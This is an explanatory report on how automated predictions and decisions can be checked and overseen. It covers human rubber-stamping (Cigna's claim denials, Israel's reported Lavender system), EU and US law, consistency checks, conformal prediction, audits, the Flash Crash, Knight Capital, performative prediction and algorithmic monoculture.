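| All | 1,800 | 4,900 | 5,100 |

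Checking every prediction would more than double the number of errors, even though each reviewer is quite accurate. Right predictions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so reviewers would mark more right predictions as wrong than they would catch real errors. Medical screening produces false alarms in the same way. Review is more useful where the model is often wrong, or where missing an error does much more harm than creating one.

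Uncertain AI predictions made radiologists less accurate in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, and these reviewers will face the same problem. An organization that sends uncertain cases to people may do better to hide the model's answer, at least until they have formed their own. The Swedish mammography trial did this with the program's marks on higher-risk images, but radiologists still read every image, which would take too much staff time in most other uses of fast models.

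Checking a random sample is still useful for estimating how often the model is wrong, though it leaves nearly all of the errors uncorrected.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

The health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to review claims for common and fairly cheap tests and treatments. It compares the codes for the procedure and the patient's illness and flags pairs that aren't on an approved list. PxDx shows what can happen to human review when software produces decisions in bulk, although it is not a learned model and doesn't predict anything.

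ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is 100 hours of work. At five minutes each, the denials would have taken 25,000 hours. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the two months. Another, a former Cigna doctor, said that doctors signed off on denials in batches, and that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

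One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, a doctor, appealed to Cigna and lost, then went to an outside reviewer, who read his records and found the test necessary. This took seven months. Neither a single case nor the appeals as a whole can show how often the denials were wrong, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

Reviewing each claim properly would have removed much of the financial reason for the system. Former executives told ProPublica that processing an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected the change to produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. At $200 a review, properly checking those claims would have cost about $3.6 million. Cigna, which until then had paid for every one of these tests without looking at the file,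 added the test to the list.

Cigna (2023) replied that reports had misrepresented PxDx, and that it speeds up payments to doctors and is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". PxDx isn't a learned model, but it is a fixed procedure for matching codes, which is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. Cigna also says that 94% of the claims reviewed this way are paid automatically. Because the review happens after treatment, Cigna says, nobody is refused care, but patients can still be left with the bill.

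Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed, given that Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In the surviving claims, the patients accuse Cigna of breaching its duty to plan members and of unfair competition. The judge dismissed a third claim, for the denied benefits.

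Both sides set out their positions in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). The patients call the doctors' role "superficial rubber-stamping". Cigna calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but doesn't give another. It says that its doctors looked at the codes, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It also argues that the time spent doesn't matter legally, because the system identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

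No court had decided who was right by August 2026, when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two remaining named plaintiffs proposed to ask in late October for permission to represent other patients. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark people for possible killing during the war in Gaza. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had learned from data on known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it had marked up to 37,000 people.

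According to the report, the military approved the system's use after checking a few hundred of its results by hand and finding about 90% of them correct. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people the system marked, about 3,700 would have been marked wrongly. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and contributed nothing except a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the target was a man, so it could not have caught a man whom the system had mistaken for a militant.

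The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The accounts conflict on the main facts, and outsiders cannot see the records that could resolve the conflict.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions the person has explicitly consented to and decisions necessary for a contract. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

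The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

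The ruling did not set a threshold for when a lender relies too strongly on a score. A lender that follows the score 98% of the time may be accepting it without checking, or may have checked carefully and found it right, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring or hiring, to design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. It specifically requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act doesn't apply to military systems.

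Several US states have passed rules on how health insurers can deny care. The patients suing Cigna rely on a California law that they say requires licensed doctors, not computers, to decide whether care is medically necessary. A newer California law, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI, algorithms or other software tools deny care on medical grounds, so an insurer couldn't escape it by showing that its system only matches codes. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make such denials, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgment.

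State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover many American workers. These three states also don't set a minimum time for a review. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who rubber-stamped the output of matching software would have difficulty complying with the state's rules, which require an objective and flexible evaluation of each case. To enforce such a rule, a regulator needs to know what the doctor looked at and for how long. In Cigna's case, that information became public because journalists obtained the company's internal spreadsheets.

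## How can a prediction be tested before its outcome is known?

Nobody can score a forecast before its outcome is known, but some errors can be found earlier. A model's forecasts may contradict one another, and an expert may be able to check a sample of its answers. Past errors can show how wide a margin to put around a new prediction, and accuracy on questions that resolve soon gives some evidence of accuracy on questions that take decades. None of these methods can prove that a particular forecast is right, and most of them assume that new cases resemble old ones. Testing a model on past events is also quick, but information about the outcomes can leak into the test.

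### Forecasts that contradict each other

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of not happening. We can treat these as prices for tickets that pay £1. A bettor sells the forecaster a ticket on "yes" for 60p and one on "no" for 50p, collecting £1.10. Exactly one ticket wins, so the bettor pays out £1 and keeps 10p whatever happens. If the two probabilities had added to less than 100%, the bettor would have bought both tickets instead. A set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss is called a Dutch book, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes that one exists exactly when a forecaster's probabilities are inconsistent.

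Other rules cover combinations of events. The chance that two events both happen can't exceed the chance of either one, and

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Suppose a forecaster gives a rate cut a 40% chance, and gives house prices a 50% chance of rising if the cut happens. The chance of both should then be 20%. If the forecaster says 35%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, though this check can't show which.

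Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed checking whether a model's answers contradict each other when the model outperforms people, because no human expert can mark those answers. They tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, but it changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), for 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. Searching deliberately for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

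The language models of the time did much worse. When GPT-4 forecast an event and its opposite, the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 11% of pairs. For 78 of 1,560 defendants, GPT-3.5 denied bail but granted it when the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse.

Reducing one kind of contradiction didn't reduce the others. When GPT-4 was told to think about the opposite question, its failure rate on opposite questions fell from 11% to 3%, but its failure rate on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17%.

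### Does consistency go with accuracy?

A forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance and its opposite 10% passes the first check, because the two add up to 100%, even if the event is nearly impossible. Someone who answers 50% to every question also passes that check but fails the rule for conditional forecasts, under which the chance of both events happening should be 50% × 50%, or 25%, rather than 50%.

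Consistency could still be useful if more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), using ten consistency rules and forecasters built on eight language models. They measured each contradiction by the profit a bettor could make from it, then compared each forecaster's average with its Brier score on questions with known outcomes. A positive correlation means that forecasters with larger contradictions were less accurate.

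| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting-site questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The ten rules together did only slightly better than an exam unrelated to forecasting, so much of the correlation may reflect the models' general ability. The conditional rule did well on both sets of questions, which makes it more promising. But the study covered few forecasters, and the best of ten rules will usually look better than it is.

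The researchers also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. The adjustments made it more consistent on the rules they targeted, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success with a GPT-5.1 forecaster on ForecastBench questions. For each question, a language model wrote related ones, such as its opposite, and the forecaster answered them all. A second model, trained on past outcomes, then read the forecaster's answers and reasoning and revised the forecasts. This reduced contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%.

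Two simpler methods removed every contradiction. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set of numbers improved the Brier score by 2.8%, but having an untrained language model reconcile the forecasts worsened the score by 4.0%. Contradictions can therefore help locate errors, but a forecaster needs evidence about the events to correct the errors.

Revisions can also be checked for consistency. If a forecaster says 70% today and we can predict that she will say 80% after thinking longer, she should say 80% now. *Martingale Score* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a language model's current belief predicts its next revision, and this score predicted accuracy on problems with known answers. But in *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), training models to avoid predictable revisions did not steadily improve their calibration.

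### Ranges with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new prediction. Suppose a model estimates house prices, and an estate agent wants ranges that contain the sale price at least 80% of the time. The "split" version of the method works as follows.

1. Fit the model to one set of past sales.
2. Use it to predict n other past sales, and record the size of each error.
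3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1) × 80%, rounded up.
4. Add this error to each new prediction and subtract it to get the two ends of the range.

With nine sales, the errors might be 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 19, 24 and 36 thousand pounds. The position in the list is (9 + 1) × 80% = 8, and the eighth error is £24,000. A house with a predicted price of £300,000 therefore gets a range of £276,000 to £324,000.

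If the new sale is like the nine old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when we rank all ten errors together. It has an 80% chance of being in the first eight places, and in that case the price falls within the range. In general, for any target error rate α,

P(the range contains the outcome) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their statistical pattern. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee holds even if the model fits the data extremely badly and the sample is small. However, a bad model's ranges will be too wide to be useful.

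The 80% is also an average over all the sets of nine sales the agent might have used. If sales are independent, about one set in 20 will produce ranges that contain fewer than 57% of future prices. With 999 sales instead of nine, the 57% threshold rises to about 78%.

Ranges can be right at the promised rate overall and still fail for a subgroup. Suppose 90% of the houses are ordinary and 10% are unusual, and the ranges contain the price for 95% of the ordinary houses but only 45% of the unusual ones. The overall rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, as promised, yet the ranges fail for most unusual houses. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) distinguishes this average guarantee, called marginal coverage, from the stronger conditional coverage, which would hold for each type of case separately. The difference matters in medicine, where researchers have begun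 to apply the method to radiation dose predictions, as in *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026). Ranges that are right for 90% of patients could still be wrong for most patients with unusual anatomy.

The agent could calibrate the ranges for unusual houses separately, but she would need at least nine past sales of unusual houses for a 90% range and at least 99 for a 99% range. With fewer, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, and only an infinitely wide range has the guarantee.

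The guarantee no longer holds if the distribution shifts. If prices jump after the nine sales, for example, the new errors will tend to be larger than the old ones. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) gives a weaker guarantee for non-exchangeable data, which lets coverage fall short of the target by an extra amount and so is useful only if that amount is small.

Conformal prediction also needs past outcomes over the same time span. A model that makes ten-year forecasts can't get ten-year ranges this way until some of its forecasts, or similar ones, are ten years old.

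### What a clean audit proves

For some predictions, an expert or a slower method can establish the answer now. A doctor can read the file behind an insurance claim, and a biopsy can show whether a lump is cancer. An auditor can check a random sample of predictions this way to estimate how often the model is wrong.

If a system makes no errors in n test cases, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. For 300 cases, that limit is 1%. The rule follows from the chance of finding no errors in n cases, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true error rate is p, and falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications. The approximation works well for samples of more than 30.

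One error in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 cases. The rule also assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. If she notices only half of them, finding none in 300 cases shows only that the rate is below about 2%.

Ruling out rare errors takes far more work. At five minutes a case, the time adds up as follows.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Auditor's time |
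|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

Suppose a model makes a mistake that costs £1 million once in every 10,000 decisions. The average loss is £100 per decision, but an audit of 300 random cases has a 97% chance of missing the problem. An auditor who knows which decisions could go that badly wrong can concentrate on those. If they make up 2% of all decisions, the mistake occurs in 1 in 200 of them, and an audit of 600 has about a 5% chance of missing it.

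Even a very large sample without errors can leave the reliability of a new prediction uncertain. *The First Positive* discusses a medical test with no false positives in 13,000 uses. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3 in 13,000. Because the condition was so rare, the chance that the first positive result was correct could have been anywhere from 1.7% to 100%.

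An audit can't check a forecast of a future event. For example, no expert can establish today whether a borrower will default next year. When an audit compares predictions with the results of a slower model, such as the calculations used to check GNoME's predicted crystals, finding no errors shows only that the two models' results match.

### Passing on uncertain cases

A model can also abstain, leaving its uncertain cases to a person or a slower method. Suppose a wrong decision costs £1,000 and a review costs £50. If the reviewer is always right, a review is worth paying for whenever the model's chance of error is above 5%.

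In the earlier example of 100,000 predictions with a 2% error rate, if the model abstained on the 7,500 it was least confident about, the error rate among the rest would fall to 1%. That works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its errors. Abstaining doesn't itself guarantee a particular error rate, but auditors can check a sample of the predictions the model keeps. Conformal prediction also offers a rule for abstaining. For a diagnosis, it gives a set of possible labels instead of a range, and if the set contains both "benign" and "malignant", the case goes to a doctor.

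A rule for acting on probabilities is unreliable if the probabilities are inconsistent. Li, He and Li (2026) point out in *Beyond Calibration* that a system may give a 70% chance that the evidence supports a claim and a 60% chance that it doesn't, so what the system does next depends on the wording of the question. They tested two models on 480 pairs of opposite statements, whose probabilities should add up to 100%. The totals from Jev, a model built to return probabilities, were off by 6 percentage points on average. Those from Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, were off by 29 points when the researchers read the probabilities directly from its next-word predictions, and it rejected both statements in 196 pairs.

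Jev contradicted itself mostly when it was uncertain, so a rule that sets aside uncertain cases would catch many of its contradictions. The same rule would miss many of Qwen's, because Qwen was no more consistent when it was confident.

### Watching for change

All these safeguards can fail when the cases change, so a model's users need to monitor the data it receives, which they can do before outcomes are known. Suppose 10% of the applicants in a lender's training data were self-employed. If the lender receives 2,740 applications a day, a rise to 12% would be noticeable within a day, because chance would produce such a large difference less than once in 1,000 days.

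An alarm of this kind shows that the applicants have changed, but not whether the predictions have become worse. The model may still predict well for self-employed people. The direction of any error is also hard to guess, as the heart-disease model's results in Innsbruck showed.

The opposite failure is more dangerous. In a recession, the same kinds of people may apply for loans but default more often. The applications would look normal, so the lender would learn of the problem only when borrowers started to miss payments. Missed first payments are an earlier sign than defaults, so a lender can monitor those.

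### From next quarter to the next decade

*Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* describes two approaches to long-range forecasts. In one, forecasters also predict earlier milestones that should be related to the distant outcome, and researchers score those predictions first. The other is to trust people or models with a good short-range record, on the assumption that their accuracy carries over to longer ranges.

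Evidence for that assumption is scarce. In his 2019 review, *How feasible is long range forecasting*, Luke Muehlhauser found it difficult to learn much from past forecasting exercises because the forecasts were often too vague to score and forecasters rarely stated how confident they were.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few direct tests. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chances that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022 the researchers could score all the forecasts.

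On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the others. On borders, specialists did no better (0.097 compared with 0.092). Accuracy also lasted longer on nuclear weapons, where specialists had the advantage. Error grew 2.5 times as fast with the length of the forecast on borders as on nuclear weapons. Over the 20 years between the shortest and longest forecasts, the Brier score worsened by about 0.10 for borders and 0.04 for nuclear weapons.

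This modestly supports trusting a short-range record. The study had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and just three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. It also compares groups and subjects, so it doesn't show that the individuals with the best five-year scores had the best 25-year scores.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about both the near future and threats to humanity by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between their accuracy on the 38 short-range questions with known outcomes and their beliefs about long-term risk, so choosing the people with the best record wouldn't settle the disagreement about that risk. The result can't show whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range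 questions, because nobody knows yet whose long-range estimates are right.

The short-range test was also weak. Superforecasters and experts had nearly the same accuracy, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that always predicted no change. The next group of questions can be scored in 2030.

Studies of models have mixed results and cover much shorter periods. *Forecasting Revenue with its Customer-Base Drivers* (2026) compared sales forecasts for 966 companies over periods from three to eleven months. All the models became less accurate over longer periods, but the best one kept its lead. In *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025), language models combined economists' forecasts for one year ahead better than a simple average did, but much of that advantage disappeared for forecasts two years ahead. DeepMind's storm model lost its lead over Atlantic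 forecasters between day three and day five.

Many short-range questions don't necessarily provide strong evidence either. Rethink Priorities notes that one large event can spoil forecasts on many subjects at once, as the pandemic probably did for forecasts made in 2015. Testing a model on a thousand questions from a calm year doesn't show how well it predicts during a crisis, and a 25-year period is likely to include one.

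Comparing a long-range forecast with a short-range one can at least expose contradictions between them. If the chance of an event is f each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which becomes 63.4% over a century. Someone who gives 1% for next year and 5% for the century must believe that the danger will soon fall sharply, and we can ask them why now.

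## What happens when machines act before people can step in?

A fast program can do serious damage before anyone understands what has gone wrong. On 1 August 2012, a mistake in trading software cost the US firm Knight Capital over $460 million in about 45 minutes. Automatic limits can act fast enough to stop such a program, but they can also block legitimate actions. Much of the evidence about these limits comes from accidents.

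Two of the best-documented failures happened on the US stock market. The programs involved largely followed fixed rules, so these failures show the danger of speed, not of learned prediction. Learned models bring further problems, because acting on a prediction can change the outcome, and everyone who uses the same model can make the same mistake.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced the crash to one large sale in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A mutual fund group set out to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US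 companies.

The fund could have asked a broker to handle the sale or managed it personally, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Instead it used a program designed to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The timeline below comes from the regulators' report, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

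| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | With under 1% of the morning's buy orders left, the exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
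| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

The 9% rule was flawed because heavy trading doesn't always mean that many people want to buy. Fast traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding buyers. If 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program tries to sell 4,500 in the next. If fast traders double that volume by trading with one another, it tries to sell 9,000. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. A person might have slowed down as the price fell, but the program wasn't written to take the price into account.

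Kirilenko and colleagues examined the trades of more than 15,000 accounts in the E-mini market. The 16 fastest intermediaries never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500, so together they could absorb only a small part of a 75,000-contract sale. As prices fell, the fast traders did not behave measurably differently from how they had on the three previous days. But shortly before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices fell further. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it, so the same strategy can be harmless on an ordinary day and make a crash worse.

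Other researchers dispute the regulators' account. The data company Nanex argues that the fund never placed orders designed to execute immediately, which would make it a less likely cause. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the fund's sell orders were designed to do so, but they suggest that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index broke down. Easley and colleagues found signs that trading was already abnormal hours before the crash. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Several of these explanations could be partly right. The regulators' report and the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues aren't independent evidence, because the report used an early version of the paper's analysis.

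### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. In summer 2012 it was updating its order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on 1 August. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the failure developed. (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

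1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the part of the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. The new code in 2012 reused an on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg.
4. A technician installed the new code on only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

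When customers' orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, they activated Power Peg, which kept trading because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%.

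Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails warning of a "Power Peg disabled" error. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff didn't act on them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. If the unwanted positions grew steadily, they passed that limit in about a second. But the limit couldn't stop orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

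Staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. The loss brought the firm close to bankruptcy, and it later paid a $12 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

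Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### What automated trading improves

Automation has also made trading cheaper. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied the New York Stock Exchange in 2003, when it began to update its price quotes automatically. The exchange introduced the change for different shares at different times, so they could separate its effect from general trends. Algorithmic trading increased, and the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) narrowed for large companies. The evidence for smaller companies was weaker.

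Fast traders can also help prices reflect news sooner. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, found that fast traders on Nasdaq tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors. Kirilenko and colleagues found a similar pattern before the Flash Crash, when prices were still higher 20 seconds after fast traders had bought. But some of this success may come from beating slower traders in latency races, and most investors gain little from a price that is correct a few seconds earlier.

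These benefits are small on each trade but occur every day, while crashes are rare and expensive. A study of ordinary trading days can measure the savings from narrower spreads but can't show whether those savings outweigh the cost of a crash.

### When a prediction changes its outcome

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts when people act on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a borrower more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

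Developers often retrain a model when its data change, but here the model's own predictions cause the change. Suppose the default rate in a group of borrowers is

default rate = 0.1 + 0.5 × predicted rate.

The first model learns from years when the bank did not act on predictions, so it predicts that 10% of borrowers will default. The bank raises its interest rates in response, and 15% default. When the bank retrains the model on these results, the model predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. The table compares this example, which has a feedback factor of 0.5, with one that has a factor of 1.2.

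| Round | Predicted, factor 0.5 | Actual | Predicted, factor 1.2 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 10% | 22% |
| 2 | 15% | 17.5% | 22% | 36.4% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.8% | 36.4% | 53.7% |
| 4 | 18.8% | 19.4% | 53.7% | 74.4% |
| 5 | 19.4% | 19.7% | 74.4% | 99.3% |

With a factor of 0.5, each round halves the prediction's distance from 20%, and the predictions settle there because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. The model is then performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data its own use produces. With a factor of 1.2, the gap between prediction and outcome grows each round until nearly everyone defaults. The formula then no longer applies, because a default rate can't exceed 100%.

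Predictions can also swing back and forth. If an app predicts a traffic jam and every driver avoids the road, the road will be clear. If the app is then retrained on that day's data, it will predict a clear road, and the drivers will all come back. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example in which retraining alternates between predictions of 0 and 1 forever.

They prove that retraining settles if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β limits how quickly the slope of the error measure can change, and γ is the error measure's minimum curvature. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so ε must be below 1, as in the example. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, stresses that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any of the theorem's conditions fails. Even successful retraining can be slow, since the first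 five rounds take five years if the bank needs a year to observe defaults.

A stable model may not have the best score. When the bank's model predicts a 20% risk of default, it is perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). If it predicted 0% for everyone, the bank would charge less interest, only 10% of borrowers would default, and the score would improve to 0.10. The model would be badly calibrated, but borrowers would be better off.

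The best score can also come from a harmful prediction. Suppose a riskier group's default rate is 0.4 + 0.5 × the prediction. The stable prediction is 80%, again with a score of 0.16. But if the model predicts that everyone will default, 90% do, and the score improves to 0.10. A bank that chose its model by Brier score alone would push more borrowers into default. The bank could measure this effect by offering ordinary interest rates to randomly chosen borrowers and comparing their default rate with everyone else's.

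### When everyone uses the same model

Suppose ten lenders use different models, each of which wrongly rejects 5% of reliable borrowers, and their mistakes are independent. Almost every reliable borrower can get a loan from at least one of them. If the lenders share one model, 5% of reliable borrowers can't get a loan from any of them. Researchers call this dependence on one model algorithmic monoculture.

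A shared model can also lower the overall quality of decisions, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person. Each firm ranks applicants using either its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

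For example, suppose two firms hire in turn from three applicants, one of them strong. Each firm's evaluator ranks the strong applicant first half of the time, and otherwise second or third with equal probability. The algorithm ranks the strong applicant first 60% of the time and second 20% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, the chance that one of them hires the strong applicant is 80%. If both use their own evaluators, the chance is about 81%, because the second evaluator may recognize the strong applicant after the first has missed them.

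Each firm still has a reason to use the algorithm. If the rival keeps its evaluator, switching raises a firm's own chance of hiring the strong applicant from 40.6% to 47.5%. If the rival has already switched, the chance rises from 37.5% to 40%. So both switch, and each ends up with a 40% chance, slightly below the 40.6% it would have had if neither had switched. This loss disappears once the algorithm ranks the strong applicant first more than 62.5% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds a limit to the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets.

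Language models do tend to make similar errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model had an average error correlation of about 0.68. Ten forecasters with equal correlations ρ are worth roughly

10 / (1 + 9ρ)

independent ones, or about 1.4 in this case. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone at 70.2%. Models from different companies may not add much variety either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

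But high correlations don't prove that the models share a flaw. Two perfect forecasters will both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, so their errors will always be identical. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that two models can also agree often because both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. Estimates of monoculture therefore depend on how much agreement researchers would expect from independent models.

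Companies could avoid some shared mistakes, without losing accuracy, by using different models. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), there are often many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, but ordinary training often doesn't produce this variety unless developers aim for it.

### Warnings about AI trading

In financial markets, many firms using similar models could sell at once. The Bank of England warned in its 2025 report *Financial Stability in Focus* that more advanced AI trading might lead firms to hold increasingly similar positions and act alike in a crisis, which would amplify shocks. It also said that AI could make markets more efficient.

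In April 2026 the Bank of England and its banking regulator said that firms were using AI in trading and credit risk assessment (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE flags AI risks in trading as adoption accelerates*). The *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) adds that the risks from AI are likely to increase, perhaps rapidly, and that the committee has asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets.

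Members of Parliament had criticized the Bank of England for a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank disagreed and said it was running simulations focused on herding. Simulations can show how herding might start, but the results depend on how the simulated traders behave.

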